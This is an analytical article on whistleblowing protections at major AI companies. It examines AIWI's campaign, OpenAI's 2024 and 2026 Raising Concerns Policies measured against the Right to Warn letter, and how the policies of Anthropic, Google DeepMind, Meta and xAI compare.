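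Asking about whistleblowing procedures can also feel risky. One respondent quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* was not well informed about their employer's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using official channels. According to a former insider, managers at one company were automatically told which of their staff had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. This comes from a single unnamed source, but such a rule would discourage the people the training was meant for from taking it.

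Wilson and colleagues promised a full analysis of the survey within months, but it does not appear to have come out. AIWI has since started a new survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. Respondents are screened more carefully, using questions that only people in the industry should be able to answer and checks for contradictory responses. The survey page includes a promise of "no metadata collection" but also mentions monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, which may worry the most cautious insiders. AIWI plans to publish a report.

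### Company culture

Koch treats Kokotajlo's case as a sign of what OpenAI was like. When Labenz asked what concerns insiders might raise, Koch included the character of a company's leadership and whether the public could trust it to manage a dangerous technology. He said that a company that punishes people for speaking up about risks does not seem able to deal well with concerns, and that "this is basically the Daniel Kokotajlo case".

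The comparison is a little loose. OpenAI's exit terms applied to departing staff whether or not they had raised a concern, and the company says it never cancelled anyone's units. The case is better evidence that OpenAI wanted to prevent future criticism than that it retaliated against Kokotajlo for a particular warning. It still reflects on the company's culture, especially as OpenAI kept pressing people to sign when they asked for more time.

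By 2026 Koch was putting more weight on the law. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had backed down because of media coverage, while the law had offered Kokotajlo "scant protection". They also described a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues saw a continuing pattern, but their stronger point was that almost nobody can prove a dismissal was retaliation, and that co-workers draw their own conclusions.

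Koch also worries that secrecy and leaks can reinforce each other. Employees who can't find out what is happening and don't trust the internal channels may leak to the press. The company then restricts information further, which leaves more employees in the same position. He had heard that something like this was happening at OpenAI, but called it hearsay.

Koch proposes giving employees a safe route to a regulator, so that companies have a reason to fix problems before someone reports them. He pointed to a Dutch study by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, which compared more than 70 companies' internal systems in 2019 and 2024 and found large improvements. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive took effect between those years and may well have helped, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of other changes.

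### Does exposure change anything?

Labenz asked Koch why a secret scandal would have more effect than one everyone could see, when the public one had so little. His example was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself Hitler in public in July 2025. xAI then launched its next model without mentioning the episode.

Koch conceded that some stories disappear with the next news cycle, but thought their effects vary enormously. Many people had already made up their minds about Musk and xAI, and the same behaviour from ChatGPT would have been a bigger story. The story about OpenAI's exit agreements supports his view, since the company announced within a week of Piper's first article that it would drop the non-disparagement clauses. Labenz suspected that Kokotajlo's willingness to lose a fortune convinced people, along with the way the story came out gradually through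 comments on a blog. If so, later whistleblowers can't count on the same response.

Koch also argued that it is better to know than not to know, and that companies behave more carefully when they expect misconduct to come out. He based this partly on faith in democratic institutions. AIWI later gathered some evidence in a 2026 newsletter, which covered six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies, including Kokotajlo. In every case, AIWI found that some change at the company followed. But AIWI had chosen its named and anonymous cases from more than 70, and well-documented cases are likely to be the ones that had an effect. The outcomes also varied a great deal. Microsoft updated some safety features of an image generator but never withdrew it, and a Tesla employee won two legal cases but remained out of work.

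The newsletter is inconsistent about Kokotajlo's influence. It first credits his case with influencing California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, then describes the direct link to policy as "unknown". The second description is safer, because the fact that both measures address problems he helped to expose does not establish that he caused the measures.

Koch ended by arguing that whistleblowers alone cannot keep the public safe. He estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are well placed to notice the most serious problems, and that perhaps dozens will ever have something critical to disclose. He wanted it to be easier and safer for them to come forward, but also wanted other safeguards so that public safety would not depend on one employee having the courage to speak.

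## How far do OpenAI's later policies meet the demands?

OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, its anonymous staff hotline, in April 2024, before both the Right to Warn letter and the scandal over its exit agreements. In October 2024 it published a three-page whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI said it had "long had" this policy before publishing it. On 12 January 2026 it replaced the policy with a 13-page version. AIWI's case study dates the original policy's publication to April 2024 in one place, apparently confusing it with the hotline, and to October in another.

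The January 2026 version appears to be current. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine AI companies in July, used that version, and OpenAI does not seem to have revised it since.

### Koch's case for publication

In July 2025, AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign asking AI companies to make their whistleblowing policies public. AIWI's announcement, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), claims more than 30 backers, including Lawrence Lessig, Stuart Russell and Transparency International. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI tracked that had published its policy. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that it did so only after the scandal. The dates fit his account, since OpenAI published the policy five months after Piper's first article, but by then it also faced the SEC complaint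 and questions from senators.

The campaign asks for two levels of openness. Level 1 is the policy, which should explain who can report what, who investigates, and how the company protects people who report. Level 2 is evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports, retaliation complaints and appeals, and how satisfied whistleblowers were. Koch would also watch the share of anonymous reports, which should fall as employees come to trust the system. According to AIWI, 54% of the companies in a 2024 Dutch study published whistleblowing statistics, but none of the six AI companies did.

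Koch calls publication "a bit of a litmus test" because it requires almost nothing of companies. A company that takes whistleblowing seriously will already have a policy and measure its results, so it only has to release them. Having nothing to release suggests that a company doesn't take whistleblowing seriously.

This argument works better against companies that refuse than in favour of those that agree, because agreeing to an easy request proves little about a company. Publication also carries some risk, because a company that breaks a published promise could face the kind of securities claim that Wilson and colleagues described. At least one company thought it had something to lose, since The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

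Koch conceded that "you can have a great looking policy and it still doesn't perform". Managers may ignore the procedure, investigators may lack the resources to follow up, and retaliation may be too informal for the rules to cover. He added that Level 2 evidence might not be trustworthy either.

### AIWI's review

AIWI assessed the 2024 policy against Transparency International's best-practice principles and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. It published them in January 2026, along with a first look at the new version, in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The outside reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convened the group behind the international standard on internal whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer. Two others came from AIWI's host, Whistleblower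 Netzwerk, so the panel was not wholly independent of AIWI.

AIWI listed seven main faults in the 2024 text, and the most important for safety was its confusing scope. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), OpenAI promised to investigate alleged violations of law, regulation or its employee handbook. It treated concerns about research plans and product launches as disagreements over business decisions, and referred them to the teams in charge. An employee who thought a launch was dangerous but couldn't name a broken rule might therefore have been referred to the people who had planned it. The letter's signatories had complained of the same gap in American whistleblower law.

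OpenAI described the policy more generously in its survey answers, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It claimed that the policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns even if no specific rule had been broken.

AIWI also objected to the large role of the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. OpenAI set no deadlines for responding, and offered feedback only "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis". AIWI found no independent oversight of the system, no monitoring of how well it worked and no clear rules on who could learn a whistleblower's identity. It also doubted that employees could enforce the promise of non-retaliation, because standard American employment contracts let companies dismiss people at will.

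In the 2026 version, AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI had given its Compliance team the central role, created a separate category for safety concerns and introduced deadlines. AIWI considered the first two changes only partial fixes.

It is unclear how much AIWI contributed to the changes. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the assessment, and California's SB 53, which the new version cites, is another likely cause. AIWI discussed its findings with OpenAI before the new version came out, so it may have influenced the wording, but neither organization has identified a change that resulted.

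### What happens to a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. An employee no longer has to identify a broken rule. The process is as follows:

1. The employee raises the concern in ordinary work discussions. OpenAI prefers this but does not require it.
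2. They can take it to Compliance at any time, either directly or anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance can use the line to ask an anonymous employee further questions.
3. Compliance and relevant experts examine whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information.
4. They may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the right people are handling. Otherwise, they can take it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.
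5. Compliance tells the employee when the review is over.

OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance looks mainly at how the company made a decision, and less at whether the decision was safe. If managers gave a testing team too little time, as in Jacob Hilton's example, the process could alert senior leaders who didn't know. But if those leaders knew and went ahead anyway, Compliance could close the case.

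AIWI praised OpenAI for promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But these promises appear only in the section on misconduct, and OpenAI sets no deadline for safety concerns. The misconduct section also says OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing some cases, such as those about harassment or discrimination.

An intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so OpenAI should investigate it and the deadlines should apply. But OpenAI also lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. The policy doesn't specify who decides which process applies, and that decision could determine whether anyone investigates.

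AIWI found no way to appeal, no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for some reports. OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy.

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites research that found people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The share is high partly because many people report internally first, as about three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients did. If the two groups were comparable, reporting internally would carry about three times the risk of retaliation that going straight to the authorities does, rather than the nine times the 90% figure might suggest.

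AIWI's legal argument is stronger. The Supreme Court has ruled that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, apply only to people who have reported to the SEC. OpenAI "strongly" encourages staff to report internally, but those protections don't cover staff who report only internally.

### Comparison with the letter's four principles

OpenAI has met the letter's demands on non-disparagement more fully than those on public disclosure. The table covers both the policy and the promises OpenAI made in May and June 2024.

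| What the letter asked for | OpenAI's position in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no harm to critics' vested benefits | No non-disparagement clauses unless mutual; a promise not to cancel vested units; equal access to tender offers for former staff | Largely, through promises outside the policy |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous hotline run by Compliance, which may inform the board; freedom to contact regulators; no named expert body | Partly |
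| A culture in which current and former staff can raise concerns with those bodies and the public, while protecting trade secrets | Support for internal debate and reports to authorities; no general right to speak publicly | Partly |
| No retaliation for sharing confidential risk information publicly after other processes fail | Protection in limited cases under EU law | Not outside the EU |

**Equity and former employees.** OpenAI prohibits retaliation and told the Future of Life Institute that this includes cuts to pay or benefits, but its policy does not mention vested equity or tender offers. Outside the EU, the policy covers people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, and does not list former employees. OpenAI also left them out when the survey asked whom the policy protects, although it implied that they could use some of the reporting channels. Someone in Kokotajlo's position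 today would have to rely on the May 2024 memo and the tender-offer rules that OpenAI changed that June.

Current employees have a different problem, because OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". When an employee gets a bad review after making a complaint, the two sides often disagree about whether the review is honest.

**Anonymity.** OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify someone who uses the Integrity Line anonymously. Employees have no obvious way to check this, so the line does not appear to be "verifiably" anonymous. The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous whistleblowers, but the 2026 version omits this rule. The rule would be useful even if OpenAI's claim about metadata is true, because a manager might work out who wrote a report from its details.

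**Independent experts.** OpenAI told the Institute that staff could report to an external third party. However, the policy doesn't identify an independent expert organisation, and the outside authorities it lists are all public bodies. Employees can now go to a regulator or Congress without notifying the company first, which addresses one of the main allegations in the SEC complaint. But giving confidential information to an outside expert without permission would probably count as misconduct, which OpenAI expects colleagues to report. Its examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks".

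**Public disclosure.** In an appendix for EU countries, OpenAI acknowledges that EU law may protect people who go public in limited circumstances, including when they have already reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action in time. These legal rights already existed, so listing them was not a concession to the signatories. Outside the EU, OpenAI (2026) says, citing national security, that confidentiality agreements prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The letter's fourth principle has no exception for trade secrets.

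OpenAI's survey answer is misleading. The question was about protection for people who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "Full", but its attached note mentions only government agencies.

### The other companies

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Reports go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic expanded the policy in early 2026 to let staff make informal inquiries, but its broader whistleblowing policy remains private.

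AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or regulators. Anthropic had faced no comparable scandal, but less than three months earlier California had passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

The other three companies do not appear to have published a full policy by late 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which backs AIWI's campaign, scored policies on 29 points using public documents and companies' survey answers. Its governance grades come from a separate expert panel and also reflect company structure.

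| Company | Public whistleblowing policy | Policy quality (out of 10) | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partial | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | F |

The top three quality scores are too close to support a ranking. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the Integrity Line offers it. It also gave OpenAI full marks for deadlines that don't apply to safety concerns. OpenAI's overall score, an average of five category scores, would rise to about 5.6 if the zero were corrected, then fall to about 4.8 if the credit for deadlines were also removed.

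Google's score depends heavily on its own description of policies that outsiders can't read. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 10 each for protecting responsible disclosures to the media. By July 2026, Anthropic's score had fallen to 0 and OpenAI's to 5, while Google's was still 10. The most likely explanation is that the Institute checked the new texts Anthropic and OpenAI had published, but had only Google's description to go on. If so, this is a good argument for Koch's campaign, because publishing the policies revealed a weakness that didn't show in the companies' survey answers.

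A reasonable score does not guarantee that former staff can criticize a company freely, as Meta's case shows. Meta has a policy for its staff and is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic AI risks, but it is also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling prohibits her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The case is not about AI safety, but it involves the kind of contract that OpenAI abandoned in 2024.

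xAI has a private policy. In its 2025 survey answers, it said that the policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, and protected external reports only if they went to a competent authority. An xAI employee worried about a dangerous but legal project would therefore get little help from it.

In December 2025, AIWI promised an in-depth evaluation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, and in January 2026 it said that a fuller review of OpenAI's new text would follow soon. Neither appears to have come out by early December 2026. Evidence of how the systems work in practice is also missing. The Institute gave all nine companies zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. A zero means that the Institute found no information about such measurements, so some companies may still make them. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy but has not committed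 to publishing the results.
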